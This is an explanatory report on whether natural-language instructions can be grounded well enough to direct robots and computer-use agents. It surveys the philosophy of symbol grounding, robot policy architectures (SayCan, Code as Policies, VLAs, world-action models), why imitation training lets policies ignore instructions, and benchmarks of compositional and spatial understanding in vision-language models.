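# Can natural-language goals be grounded well enough to direct robots and computer-use agents?

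## What does it mean to ground a goal stated in words?

In research on language and robotics, grounding means connecting words to the things, relations, actions and end states in the world that they stand for. Philosophers and cognitive scientists took up the subject first, asking how a symbol inside a computer could mean anything. It became an engineering problem when people began giving ordinary-language instructions to machines that move objects and operate software. If someone tells a kitchen robot to "put the red mug to the left of the plate", whether it does the right thing depends on how it connects those words to the objects and positions on the table in front of it.

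People easily understand "put the red mug to the left of the plate," but several details must be settled before it can direct a robot's movement. "The red mug" and "the plate" must each pick out one object, called the referent, and "red" must describe the mug, not the plate. "To the left of" names a relation that depends on someone's viewpoint, because a plate has no front. If the robot faces the speaker across the table, the speaker's left is the robot's right. The end state must also be specified. Presumably the mug should stand upright on the table, reasonably near the plate, with the gripper no longer holding it. Nobody would accept a mug on the floor a metre to the left of the plate, even though it satisfies the spatial relation.

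Some things must also stay as they are. The robot could achieve the stated relation by sliding the plate to the right of the mug, and only the grammar of "put" rules that out. The sentence doesn't mention the coffee in the mug or the glass in the way, though the speaker would certainly mind if the robot spilled the coffee or knocked over the glass.

### The machines that receive such instructions

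A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network trained on images and text, often pictures paired with captions, so that it can relate the two. It can answer a question about a mug in a photograph or mark where the mug is, but it cannot move anything by itself.

A policy is the rule a robot uses to choose its next action from what it currently observes. A language-conditioned policy also uses an instruction in words. Engineers commonly train one on demonstrations, which are recordings of the task done properly, often by a person steering the arm. Each demonstration pairs the camera images at each moment with the movement the arm made, and a single sentence describing the task labels the whole recording. Training adjusts the policy's neural network until it outputs roughly the recorded movements when given the images and the sentence. Many current policies start as vision-language models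 (VLMs), which engineers train further on robot demonstrations to produce vision-language-action models (VLAs).

A weakness of this kind of training is that it rewards the network for copying the movement, whatever information the network used to work it out. *Encoded but Not in Control* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) points out that many robot datasets repeatedly pair each scene with a single task. In such data, the scene alone can be enough to infer what to do, so the network can learn to copy the movement without using the sentence.

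A computer-use agent is a model that operates software through screenshots, clicks and keystrokes. A screen counts as an environment here because it has a state that persists between actions, the agent observes part of that state, and the agent's actions change it, sometimes irreversibly, as when it sends an email. Words also refer to things in this environment. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), include bank accounts and computer file systems among the worlds that a speaker's intent can be about. "Move the January invoice into the Paid folder" has much the same structure as the instruction about the mug, with two referents, a relation, an end state and other files that should stay where they are.

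### A minimal formalism

An instruction *i* and the scene *s* at the moment someone gives it together determine a set of acceptable executions, *G*(*i*, *s*), which is the success condition. An execution, τ, is everything that happens after the instruction, including the final state. The set has many members, because the mug may stand five centimetres from the plate or ten and the gripper may approach from either side. It depends on *s* as much as on *i*, so the same instruction gives a different set once somebody has moved the mug.

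A policy is a function *f*(*o*, *i*) = *a* that maps an observation *o* (usually camera images) and the instruction *i* to an action *a*. The robot applies it repeatedly until the task ends. A reward model is a function *R*(τ, *i*) that scores an execution τ against the instruction. Ideally, the score is high for executions in *G*(*i*, *s*) and low for all others.

Let *Ĝ*(*i*, *s*) be the set of outcomes that the system's behaviour is actually directed towards. A grounding error is a mismatch between *Ĝ* and *G*, the set the speaker intended. If the robot takes the wrong mug, the two sets may have no member in common. A mismatch is harder to detect when the sets coincide in every scene the developers tried but differ in others. Experimenters can't observe *Ĝ* directly. One successful run shows only that one outcome fell inside *G*, which is compatible with many candidates for *Ĝ*, including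 "move whatever usually gets moved on this table". To narrow down the candidates, experimenters have to vary the instruction and the scene and observe how the behaviour changes.

Reward models can contain the same mismatch. A reward model that confuses left with right gives high scores to the wrong executions, so a policy trained on those scores has the wrong objective (goal misspecification). Even when the objective is correct, a policy can learn a different goal that matched it during training (goal misgeneralisation).

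Instructions leave out some of what people want. Bender and Koller distinguish an expression's conventional meaning, which stays constant across its uses, from the communicative intent behind a particular use, which the listener has to work out from the situation. The boundary can be blurred, as with the spilled coffee. One could argue that an execution which spills it never belonged in *G*, or that it did belong and the instruction was incomplete. Many cases are clearer. For example, a robot can connect every word to the right thing and still disappoint its owner, who forgot to mention that the mug was for a guest sitting at the other end.

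### Three tests

When a policy receives an instruction and acts, we can separately test whether the system represents the instruction's meaning, whether that meaning influences the action, and whether it determines the action.

To test whether the network represents the meaning, researchers record its internal activity while it processes the instruction. They then train a small separate classifier, called a probe, to identify from that activity which object the instruction names. If the probe does well on cases it was not trained on, the activity contains that information. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews problems with this inference. A probe may memorise its training examples, so some researchers compare its accuracy with that of a probe trained on randomly assigned labels. A probe can also recover a property that was of no use for the network's task. Because the probe and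 the network learn separately, even high probe accuracy doesn't show that the network uses the information.

We can test whether words influence an action by changing the words, keeping everything else fixed, and seeing whether the action changes. This is a low bar, because even a nonsense sentence that makes a robot arm hesitate counts as influence.

Deciding is much more demanding. In an instruction-swap test, the experimenter replaces the instruction with another that is equally feasible in the same scene and checks whether the behaviour changes to match. In the notation above, the execution should fall in *G*(*i′*, *s*) for every feasible instruction *i′*.

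In this report, "represented" means only that a network's activity carries information about a property. Philosophers often use "represents" in a stronger sense. Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* proposes three criteria: a pattern of activity must carry information about the property, the system must use that information to perform its task, and it must be possible for the pattern to misrepresent the property. In robotics, systems have information without using it often enough that the two need separate words.

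A robot policy can represent the meaning of an instruction, and that meaning can influence the robot's movement, without determining which object it moves. Suppose the policy's demonstrations in a kitchen always moved the red mug, and the owner now asks for a blue mug beside it. A probe of the policy's internal activity correctly identifies "blue mug", and the arm's path differs slightly from the one it takes when the owner asks for the red mug. But the gripper still picks up the red mug and sets it down neatly to the left of the plate. This is a wrong-object failure, though it would look like a success in a video without sound.

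Jiang and colleagues observed this pattern in real policies, including GR00T N1.7, a VLA they ran on a benchmark of simulated pick-and-place tasks. When the instruction named a different object that was visible and within reach, the arm went for the old target in 96.5% of trials and for the requested one in 1.3%. The wording still strongly affected whether the arm completed its original task. Replacing the instruction with a random sentence cut the policy's success rate on that task from 98.5% to 52.8%. Probes also recovered the newly requested target from the policies' internal activity with high accuracy.

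In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested π0.5, a VLA from Physical Intelligence, by keeping the instruction the same and swapping the named object's position with another object's. The arm mostly went to where the named object had stood during training. By a strict count, it reached the moved object in 29 of 200 episodes. When they blocked the internal route by which the image-processing part of the network takes in the instruction, that number fell to 0. So the model was using the named object's location in the current image to steer the arm in those 29 episodes, but in most of the others something else determined where the arm went.

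In the kitchen, this would be a robot that responds to "red mug" by reaching for the corner where the red mug used to stand. The words select the destination, but only through a remembered location. An instruction-swap test can miss this, because a policy that had memorised one location per name would pass every swap if all the objects were in their training positions. Since *G* depends on the scene as well as the instruction, a convincing test of whether meaning decides the action has to move the objects as well as change the words.

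### The symbol grounding problem

These tests raise the older question of whether a machine's symbols can mean anything at all. Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, compared a machine to someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary, where every entry explains characters with more characters. A person who already speaks another language might eventually decipher it, as cryptologists do, by drawing on that language and on experience of the world. A person with no first language would go from one definition to another without ever learning what the characters mean. Harnad held that a program that manipulates symbols purely by their shape is in this second position. We can make sense of its outputs, but that sense is "parasitic on the meanings in our heads".

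Defenders of symbolic AI replied that the program could be connected to cameras and other devices. Harnad thought this radically underestimated the work of picking out the objects and events that symbols refer to. He remarked that if every dictionary entry had the right connection to the world, we would hardly need the definitions. He proposed tying elementary names to learned detectors, which extract from sensory input the features that separate, say, horses from mules and donkeys. Other words would get their meanings from combinations of those names.

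Thirty years later, Bender and Koller applied a related argument to language models. They define meaning as the relation between expressions and the communicative intents people use them to convey. A model trained only to predict text has access to the expressions but not the intents, so in their view it cannot learn the relation, however much text it reads. Their example is a hyper-intelligent octopus that taps an underwater telegraph cable between two castaways, learns the statistics of their messages, and eventually cuts the cable and impersonates one of them. It manages small talk but fails when the other castaway, chased by a bear, asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. In a detail close to the mug example, the octopus has never seen the objects under discussion, so it could not pick out a word's referent from a set of physical alternatives.

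Bender and Koller's argument is explicitly about training on form alone. They allow that a system could learn meaning from text combined with other data, such as photographs or records of whether a conversation succeeded, to the extent that those data capture what speakers intend. VLMs and policies trained on demonstrations have such data, so the argument as it stands does not apply to them.

Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière defend even the text-only models. Their paper *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), named for the lists of numbers that language models process in place of symbols, distinguishes five things that researchers have called grounding. These include links from words to sensory representations or to other words, and the common ground that speakers establish in conversation. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that only referential grounding, the connection between a representation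 and the thing it is about, solves Harnad's problem, since the other kinds tie representations to further representations. The same objection applies to Harnad's detectors, because someone still has to explain what connects the sensory representations to the world.

Coelho Mollo and Millière set two conditions for reference. An internal state must carry information about something in the world, and it must have a history of selection, through evolution, learning or training, that gave it the function of carrying that information. The causal chain between the state and the thing may be long. Most people have never been near enriched uranium but can think about it because others have told them about it, and text written by people could give a model a similar link. They find the selection in the stage of training in which human raters reward a chatbot for true answers. Training preserved the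 states that helped produce those answers because the answers matched the world.

On this account, having a camera or a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. In a blog post on *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière add that a language model connected to a robot doesn't gain a new ability to refer just because another component moves. They find vision-language-action models (VLAs) more interesting, because training keeps at least some of a VLA's internal states because they help it choose actions that produce the right result.

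We still have to ask what the training selected for. If the red mug stood in the same corner in every demonstration, tracking the corner would have been as useful as tracking the mug, so it is not obvious which one the resulting state refers to. The π0.5 experiment suggests that this is a practical problem as well as a philosophical one. Coelho Mollo and Millière themselves suggest that the contents of such systems' states may not match human concepts.

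The dispute is still open. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees that referential grounding is the relevant kind but argues that the problem remains unsolved. Wolfgang Stegemann, commenting under the blog post, rejects the whole approach. He argues that a thermometer's reading correlates with temperature although the thermometer understands nothing, and that more elaborate causal connections would not change that. They disagree about whether causes and functions could ever be enough for meaning, which experiments with mugs will not settle.

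The experiments do not require settling the disagreement between Stegemann and Millière. *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (Müller, 2015) separates a hard problem of grounding from an easy one, borrowing the labels from the debate about consciousness. The hard problem is how physics gives rise to meaning, including the experience of understanding. The easy problem, which is easy only by comparison, is how to explain and reproduce the "behavioral ability and function of meaning" in artificial agents. Whether words can direct a robot is part of the easy problem. The tests of representation, influence and decision measure what a probe can recover, what changes when the words change, and where the gripper closes. Stegemann and Millière could agree on how many times a robot picked the wrong mug after its instructions were swapped.

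Müller also asks whose success one robotics project's "communicative success" was supposed to be, since the programmers had defined the aim from outside. That question is hard to answer for anyone who claims that meaning arose in the machine unaided. It is easy to answer for a robot asked for the mug, because the person who asked sets the standard for success.

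## How does a sentence become an action?

Several kinds of system can turn "put the red mug to the left of the plate" into the movement of a robot arm. They differ mainly in which component receives the sentence and what that component passes on. Anything it leaves out can no longer affect the movement. Early designs gave the sentence to a language model, which sent the arm a simpler command. Most current designs feed the sentence into the network that produces the movement. This removes the need to translate it into a command from a fixed list or a line of code, but makes it harder to find where a misunderstanding arose.

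### Choosing from a menu of skills

Google researchers published SayCan in 2022. Their robot had a fixed menu of skills that it had already learned, each with a short description such as "pick up the red mug". Li, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When the World Is the Test Suite*, explain how the system chose among them. A language model scored each description as a possible next step, and a separately trained value function estimated how likely the skill was to succeed from the robot's current situation. The system then ran the skill *k* with the largest value of

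*p*(*k* | *i*, *h*) × *q*ₖ(*s*)

where *p* is the language model's score, given the instruction *i* and the list *h* of skills already run, and *q*ₖ(*s*) is the estimated chance that skill *k* succeeds in scene *s*. After each skill the system chose again.

The multiplication compensates for the language model's inability to see the room. If the robot is at the far end of the kitchen, "pick up the red mug" may be the best match for the instruction, but its chance of success is close to zero, so the robot correctly chooses "go to the table" instead.

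Now put the robot at the table, with a blue mug directly in front of it and the red one half hidden behind a cereal box. With invented numbers, the choice might look like this:

| Skill | Language model's score | Chance of success | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the red mug | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.080 |
| Pick up the blue mug | 0.15 | 0.90 | 0.135 |
| Go to the sink | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.045 |

The robot picks up the blue mug, although the language model scored the red one more than five times as high. Multiplying the scores works well when the competing skills are steps towards the same goal. When the skills act on different objects, the robot can choose the wrong object because it is easier to grasp.

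The menu also limits which instructions the robot can carry out. "To the left of the plate" has an effect only if some skill has a similar description. If the nearest item is "put down the mug", the command omits the position, even if the language model interpreted it correctly. Inner Monologue, also from 2022, addressed a different weakness by adding written feedback to the language model's input before each choice, such as a description of the scene or a report on whether the last skill had worked.

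### Writing a program

Code as Policies, from the same period, replaced the menu with a programming language. Its developers showed a language model a few worked examples and had it write Python code for each new instruction. As Li and colleagues describe it, the code calls perception functions to locate things, does geometry on the results, and calls control functions to move the arm. For the mug, the program might be:

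```
mug = find("red mug")
plate = find("plate")
target = (plate.x - 0.15, plate.y)
place(mug, target)
```

The noun phrases become arguments to `find`, which might be an object detector or a VLM. The relation becomes a subtraction, and the verb becomes `place`. Since arithmetic can express any position, nobody has to prepare a skill for "left of the plate" in advance.

An engineer can also find mistakes by reading the code. The minus sign probably means the robot's left, so for a speaker on the other side of the table it should be a plus. The language model made up the fifteen centimetres, because the sentence gives no distance. None of the four lines accounts for the coffee. The first line is the most dangerous, because if `find("red mug")` returns the coordinates of the blue mug, the other three lines will run without error on the wrong object.

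A robot can also miss its grasp after identifying the right object. Li and colleagues open with a composite example in which a program has to put a moka pot on a stove. The program locates the pot correctly but aims for the centre of its outline, so the robot's fingers close on air beside the handle. A coding agent looks at the images from just before and after the attempt, changes the target to the handle and runs the program again.

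This loop of running, inspecting and repairing is the main development since Code as Policies. In one such system, ASPIRE, a coding agent uses a library of earlier fixes and a record of every perception and control call. Its developers tested it on LIBERO-PRO, which alters the tasks of LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tabletop tasks. Together, the library and the record raised average success from 14% to 62%. Li and colleagues report that on altered benchmarks like this one, such systems score well above the published results for policies trained on demonstrations.

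One reason may be that a program has to pick out an object before it can act on it. `place` needs an argument, and the program above gets it from the words and the current image, not from which objects usually get moved on this table. A coding agent that keeps repairing the program against the same few scenes could still write in a bias toward those objects. Some developers have since dropped the program too, and let a general-purpose model with no robot training choose each movement target.

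### Producing the movement directly

Programs and menus both depend on control functions or skills that somebody has supplied. A VLA doesn't need them because it outputs the movement itself. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) credits RT-2, a Google DeepMind model from 2023, with establishing that what a network learns from images and text on the web can transfer to robot control. RT-2 divided each dimension of a movement, such as how far the gripper goes forward, into 256 levels, and its VLM produced the number of a level just as it would produce the next word in a text. OpenVLA (2024) is an openly available model of the same type with seven billion parameters.

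Both learned by imitation. For a moment in a demonstration with observation *o* and instruction *i*, let *A* be the movement that the demonstrator made next. Training adjusts the network to minimise the average, over all demonstrations, of

−log π(*A* | *o*, *i*)

where π(*A* | *o*, *i*) is the probability that the network gives to the recorded movement. The loss is zero if the network was certain of the right movement and grows as the probability falls.

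Physical Intelligence's π0 (2024) kept the VLM but used a second network, the action expert, to produce movements. According to Jiang and colleagues, its successor, π0.5, also couples a pretrained VLM to an action expert, which generates short sequences of movements called chunks.

At the start of each control step, π0.5's encoder cuts each camera image into small square patches and turns every patch into a list of numbers, called a token. The model also splits the instruction into tokens, roughly one per word or part of a word. The image and instruction tokens then go into the backbone together.

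Before anything moves, the tokens pass through the backbone. This is a transformer, a network whose layers repeatedly update each token with a weighted mixture of information from the others. The weights, known as attention, depend on the tokens themselves. A patch that shows a red handle can take in information from the tokens for "red mug", and vice versa. If this works, the output tokens distinguish the mug to be moved from the one beside it. It can fail if, for instance, the model associates "red" with the plate.

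The action expert now has to produce the next chunk of arm commands, covering roughly a second. It starts with a chunk of random numbers and turns them into a movement by a method called flow matching. To train it, engineers take a demonstrated chunk *A* and a chunk of random noise ε, and mix them in a proportion *t* between 0 and 1:

*A*ₜ = (1 − *t*)ε + *tA*

At *t* = 0 this is pure noise and at *t* = 1 it is the demonstrated movement. As *t* increases, the mixture moves in a straight line from one to the other with velocity *A* − ε. The network sees the mixture, the value of *t* and the tokens from the backbone, and learns to predict that velocity *v* by minimising the average of

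‖*v*(*A*ₜ, *t*, *o*, *i*) − (*A* − ε)‖²

When the robot is running, there is no demonstrated movement to mix in. The action expert starts from noise and repeatedly takes a small step in the direction it predicts:

next chunk = current chunk + δ × *v*(current chunk, *t*, *o*, *i*)

Suppose one number in the chunk, the gripper's sideways movement, starts as noise at +1 cm and should end at −4 cm. The correct velocity is −5, so with a step size δ of 0.1 the number falls by 0.5 cm at each step and reaches −4 cm after ten steps. In practice the predicted velocity changes a little from step to step, because the network has to estimate the final value from the partly denoised chunk, the images and the words.

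Flow matching is more complicated than predicting the movement in one go, but it avoids averaging different movements together. Suppose that half the demonstrations at this table move the red mug and half move the blue one. If a network trained to minimise squared error on the movement had no way to distinguish the two cases, it would learn their average, and the gripper would close on the gap between the mugs. With flow matching, different random starts lead to different complete movements, some towards the red mug and some towards the blue, and the sentence is supposed to determine which mug the robot moves.

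The robot then carries out some or all of the chunk, takes new images and begins again.

In this design, the sentence reaches the arm only through attention. The action expert can attend to the instruction tokens directly, or to image tokens that already carry some information from the instruction. If it attends to neither very much, as Jiang and colleagues' attention measurements suggest, the arm can still move smoothly and competently towards a target chosen mainly from the images. No step in the network corresponds to `find("red mug")`, so an engineer can't simply read off which object the network chose.

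The language model inside a VLA may also contribute less to benchmark results than expected. topicqueue's robotics newsletter *Gemini Robotics Released One Policy From Feet to Fingertips* describes TurboVLA, which has no large language model between the camera and the arm. It encodes the image and the sentence separately and lets the two exchange information through a small module. With 0.2 billion parameters, it averaged 97.7% on LIBERO. Either those tasks need very little understanding of language or a small module supplies enough of it, and we can't tell which from the score alone.

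### Predicting the images as well

A VLA learns movements only from recordings that include the movements, and collecting those usually means paying people to steer robots. Video of people doing things with their hands is far more plentiful, but it contains no arm commands. A world-action model (WAM) can use it because the network learns to predict future images as well as actions. In outline, the loss has two parts:

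loss = image prediction error + λ × action prediction error

where λ sets how much the second part counts. For a video of somebody washing a cup, engineers can leave the second part out and the network still learns how cups and water behave.

NVIDIA introduced the current example, GR00T 2, on 9 November 2026. The journalist 易 (2026) explains in *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？* that a single network predicts the future images and the robot's actions together. When the robot pushes a part into a slot, the model has to predict both how the arm will move and what will happen when the part touches the slot.

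NVIDIA built GR00T 2 on its Cosmos models. According to NVIDIA's *Beyond VLAs How World Action Models Reshape Robot Manipulation*, one transformer in Cosmos 3 handles reasoning and text. Its output guides a second transformer, which generates video and actions by removing noise step by step. In such a model, the sentence therefore influences both the predicted video and the robot's movement. If the predicted images show the blue mug moving, somebody could in principle stop the robot before it touches anything, a check that a VLA doesn't offer.

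The robot's movement can fail to match the predicted future, though. NVIDIA's *What Is a World Action Model?* warns that training on ordinary two-dimensional video can leave a model with a poor sense of depth, so that the robot overshoots or undershoots even when its predictions look correct. The predicted video could show the right mug arriving at the right place while the real gripper closes two centimetres short. Some WAMs also drop the check to run faster. FastWAM, one of the models that Jiang and colleagues tested, learns from video during training but does not predict future images when it runs.

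*Practice Makes Precise*, NVIDIA's own announcement (Docca, 2026), mentions 100,000 hours of first-person human video for GR00T 2, which is the part that the company has made public. 易 gives the totals for pretraining as about 403,000 hours of human video, 10,000 hours of demonstrations with a handheld gripper, and 23,500 hours of people steering robots. Human video is more than nine-tenths of the total, and it seems to help. As NVIDIA added more of it, the model's average progress through 72 real-robot tasks rose from 50% to 70%.

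NVIDIA also tried the model on 50 tasks. Docca reports that it completed 40 of them at least once without any demonstrations. A task would count even if the robot succeeded only once in ten attempts, so this isn't an 80% success rate. 易 puts the average success rate without demonstrations at 40%, a number missing from NVIDIA's announcement. That is consistent with Docca's figure and is a better guide to how the model would do on a new task. Docca reports average success rates of 71% with one demonstration per task and 95% with five.

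Even the 95% is hard to interpret as evidence of grounding. The five demonstrations show the robot which task to do at that table as well as how to do it. If each table has only one task, a robot that ignored the instruction could score just as well.

### A slow model instructing a fast one

Large models are slow, and a robot arm needs new commands many times a second, so developers often split the work between a large model that interprets the instruction and a smaller or more specialised one that moves the robot. SayCan split the work in a similar way, but its lower level was a set of separate skills instead of a general policy.

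The upper level can pass the lower level a sentence or a list of numbers. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* gives an example of each. In Hi Robot, the upper model writes short instructions in ordinary language for a VLA to carry out. In Helix, from the company Figure, a slow VLM passes a vector, whose numbers have no fixed verbal meaning, to a policy that issues 200 commands per second. *GR00T N1* (2025), a predecessor of GR00T 2, connects the two levels more closely. Its VLM reads the image and the instruction ten times a second, and the module that generates the movements attends to the VLM's tokens.

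Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2, from July 2026, has separate models for planning and movement. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes the planning model, Gemini Robotics ER 2 (for "embodied reasoning"), as a vision-language model that works out the steps of a task, coordinates with the vision-language-action model that moves the robot, and tracks progress until the task is finished. In one demonstration, someone asks a humanoid robot to "put the watering can into the green bin in the bottom shelf." The robot walks to a table, picks up the can, takes a few steps to the shelves and puts it in the bin.

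That instruction could easily lose details as it passes from an upper model to a lower one. "Green" describes the bin and "bottom" describes the shelf. If the upper model shortened the last step to "put the can in the bin", the lower one could not tell which of several bins was meant, even if the upper model had interpreted the request correctly. An engineer who reads the log of sub-instructions can see that "green" is missing. Helix passes a vector instead, so someone would have to train a probe to find out whether the vector still encoded the colour, and then show that the fast policy used it.

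The current version of the VLA is Gemini Robotics 2.5, which Parada (*Gemini Robotics 2.5*, 2026) presented on 10 November 2026 as DeepMind's most capable. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), DeepMind tried it on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. A humanoid robot picked metal brackets out of bulk bins in the order the line needed them and put each into the matching container. The ER model followed the overall workflow while 2.5 controlled the arms and hands, and together they succeeded 96% of the time. DeepMind hasn't disclosed the number of attempts. It would also be useful to know what went wrong in the other 4%, since dropping a bracket and delivering the wrong one need different fixes.

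Adding an upper level helps with some errors. 易 reports that GR00T 2, working alone, assembled three kinds of toy successfully in 71 to 84 of 100 attempts each. With a reasoning model above it to plan, check progress and deal with dropped parts, it succeeded in 97 or 98. A model that checks the result can detect that the wrong mug has moved and send the instruction again. But the lower policy still has to act on that instruction, whether it comes in words or in something that plays the same role. If that policy always moves the red mug at this table, repeating the instruction to move the blue one will not help.

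### What the imitation loss rewards

A policy can receive the sentence at every step and still fail to act on it, partly because of the imitation loss, −log π(*A* | *o*, *i*), averaged over the demonstrations.

Suppose we train two policies with unlimited data and capacity, one that receives the images and the sentence and one that receives only the images. The lowest average loss that the first can reach is the uncertainty about the movement that remains once the images and the sentence are known, written *H*(*A* | *o*, *i*). The second can get down to *H*(*A* | *o*). What the sentence is worth to the loss is the difference between them:

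*H*(*A* | *o*) − *H*(*A* | *o*, *i*) ≤ *H*(*i* | *o*)

The term on the right is the uncertainty about the instruction for someone who can already see the scene. The inequality holds because the instruction can't give the policy more information about the movement than it adds to what the scene already shows.

If every scene in the data comes with a single instruction, the entropy of the instruction given the observation, *H*(*i* | *o*), is zero, and a policy that never receives the instruction does exactly as well as one that does. If 98% of the demonstrations at a table move the red mug and 2% move the blue one, the instruction adds at most 0.14 bits of information about the action, compared with up to one bit if the split is even.

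Even then, the sentence is useful mostly at the start of the movement. The images *o* also show the robot's own arm, and once the arm is halfway to the blue mug, its target is clear from the images. A recording may contain hundreds of moments, but the sentence reduces the loss only in those before the target becomes clear. When the robot acts on its own, its actions in those early moments determine which mug it takes.

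The same argument applies to flow matching. The network that minimises the squared error predicts the average velocity over all demonstrations consistent with its inputs. If the movement doesn't depend on the sentence once the scene is known, neither does that average.

The same upper limit applies to a WAM once we replace the movement *A* with the movement and the future images together. The limit may be higher in human video, because a person at a kitchen counter could do many things next and a caption narrows them down. Pretraining on captioned video could therefore reward the use of words much more than robot demonstrations do. That doesn't seem to be enough, since the two WAMs that Jiang and colleagues tested kept to the old target about as much as the VLAs did.

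A policy may still learn to use the sentence, but a low training loss is not evidence that it has. A policy that ignores the words would get the same loss if it made the same movements on the training data. Which kind of policy training produces depends on other things, such as what the VLM could already do and which pattern is easier to learn.

If the argument is right, policies should depend more on the words when the scene leaves the task open. Two parts of LIBERO allow a rough comparison, since each scene in LIBERO-Object has one target, while LIBERO-Goal has ten tasks in the same scene. When Jiang and colleagues replaced the instruction with a random sentence, π0.5 still completed the original task 65% of the time in LIBERO-Object but only 12% of the time in LIBERO-Goal. The two sets of tasks also differ in other ways, but GR00T N1.7 and the two WAMs show the same pattern.

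LIBERO-Goal still requires very little understanding. A policy needs only 3.3 bits to tell ten equally common tasks apart, and it can get them all by memorising which sentence goes with which movement. Learning what "left" means would not reduce its loss any further. If an object never moves between demonstrations, the loss may also be the same whether or not the policy looks at the object, which would explain why π0.5 so often reached for where an object used to be. The loss will penalise these shortcuts only if demonstrators record different instructions in the same scene, and the same instruction with the objects moved around.

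## Can vision-language models tell who did what to whom, and what is where?

Varied demonstrations can teach a policy to follow different instructions only if the network can distinguish those instructions. Many policies start as VLMs, and a robot program may call a VLM to find "the red mug". If the VLM treats "a red mug on a blue plate" and "a blue mug on a red plate" as the same description, any policy or program built on it starts out unable to distinguish them.

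Researchers usually test for such confusions using still pictures and no robot. They test compositional grounding, which means correctly interpreting a phrase from its parts and their arrangement, including which attribute belongs to which object. They also test relational grounding, which means correctly identifying how objects relate to each other, such as left of, behind or on top of. VLMs were very bad at both in 2022. They have improved a great deal since then, but much less in cluttered scenes than in tidy ones.

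### Three tests that early models failed

*Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) contains 400 handmade puzzles, each with two photographs and two captions that use exactly the same words in a different order. One pair of captions is "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants".

A model scores how well each of the four pairings of picture and caption matches. The strictest measure, the group score, requires both correct pairings to score higher than both incorrect ones. Random scores would pass one time in six, or 16.67%. Crowd workers reached 85.5%. The best model, VinVL, reached 14.5%, and OpenAI's CLIP, the most widely used of the models, reached 8%.

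A model can do worse than chance if it scores one photograph higher than the other regardless of the caption. That seems to have happened often. When both photographs came from the same series, with the same people and lighting, most of the models failed every puzzle.

Winoground is small and mixes many kinds of difficulty. Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues generated more than 50,000 cases for a test called ARO (attribution, relation and order) in *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (2022). Most cases show a picture with a correct caption and a copy of that caption with two words swapped, so guessing gives 50%. For a photograph of a horse eating grass, a model called BLIP preferred "the grass is eating the horse", with a probability of 81%. BLIP averaged 66% on spatial relations and 56% on verbs, while CLIP averaged 56% and 61%. Attributes were easier for some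 models. BLIP matched them to the right objects 88% of the time, compared with 62% for CLIP.

*What's "up" with vision-language models?* (Kamath, Hessel and Chang, 2023) introduced the third test, What's Up, which uses photographs of household objects taken for the test. In one set of four pictures, a mug is on a table, under it, to its left and to its right, and the model has to pick the right preposition for each. Because every arrangement occurs equally often, a model can't score well by assuming that mugs are usually on tables. People got 100% on a sample, and guessing gives 25%. The best of 18 models, a version of BLIP, got 47.8%, though it came close to human scores on VQAv2, a standard test of answering questions about pictures.

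### Why models could ignore word order

CLIP is a contrastive model that encodes a picture and a caption as vectors, using a separate encoder for each, and scores the pair by how similar the vectors are. Any information the model has about how the caption fits the picture must be reflected in that one number.

Suppose that the caption encoder does nothing but count words. Its vector has five places, for red, blue, green, cube and sphere, with a 1 for each word that occurs. The picture encoder does the same for what it detects. A picture of a red cube beside a blue sphere becomes (1, 1, 0, 1, 1), and the similarity is the sum of the products, place by place:

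| Caption | Vector | Similarity to the picture |
|---|---|---|
| Red cube, blue sphere | (1, 1, 0, 1, 1) | 4 |
| Blue cube, red sphere | (1, 1, 0, 1, 1) | 4 |
| Green cube, blue sphere | (0, 1, 1, 1, 1) | 3 |

The model correctly rejects the green cube but can't distinguish the first two captions. CLIP also scales its vectors to the same length, but that would change nothing here because these vectors are already equally long.

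A single vector could hold the missing information. If the encoders had a place for "red cube" and another for "blue sphere", the second caption would score lower. But even without relations, an encoder needs 110 places to list ten colours and a hundred kinds of object separately, and 1,000 to list every combination. Keeping track of which property belongs to which object is called the binding problem. Real encoders are transformers that receive the words in order, so they could fall anywhere between listing properties and objects separately and listing every combination.

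Training gives them little reason to go beyond counting. A contrastive model learns from batches of pictures with their captions. For a picture *I* with caption *C*, training minimises

−log [ exp(*s*(*I*, *C*)/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*s*(*I*, *C*ⱼ)/*T*) ]

where *s* is the similarity, *T* is a constant and the sum runs over all the captions in the batch. The loss is low when the right caption clearly outscores the others. If the others describe a beach, a birthday cake and a second-hand car, the words alone are enough, in any order. Confusing the two captions costs something only if "blue cube, red sphere" happens to be in the same batch. A robot policy can ignore its instruction for much the same reason when the scene already gives away the task.

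Yuksekgonul and colleagues shuffled the words of every caption in two standard collections, then tested models on the usual task of matching pictures to captions. Most models lost very little accuracy.

The training data also contain few spatial words. In LAION-2B, a large collection of captioned pictures from the web, Kamath and colleagues found common spatial prepositions in only about 0.2% of captions. They also tested whether CLIP's picture vectors store "on" and "under" consistently. If they do, taking the vector for "mug on table", subtracting "mug under table" and adding "bowl under table" should give a vector near "bowl on table". This worked 9% of the time, compared with 61% for the same arithmetic with colours.

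An obvious remedy is to add the swapped captions to the training batch as "hard negatives". Yuksekgonul and colleagues did this with CLIP and got large gains on ARO. But the resulting model, NegCLIP, scored only 34.4% on What's Up, against 31.0% for the original CLIP, so it had hardly learned to recognize spatial relations such as "left of".

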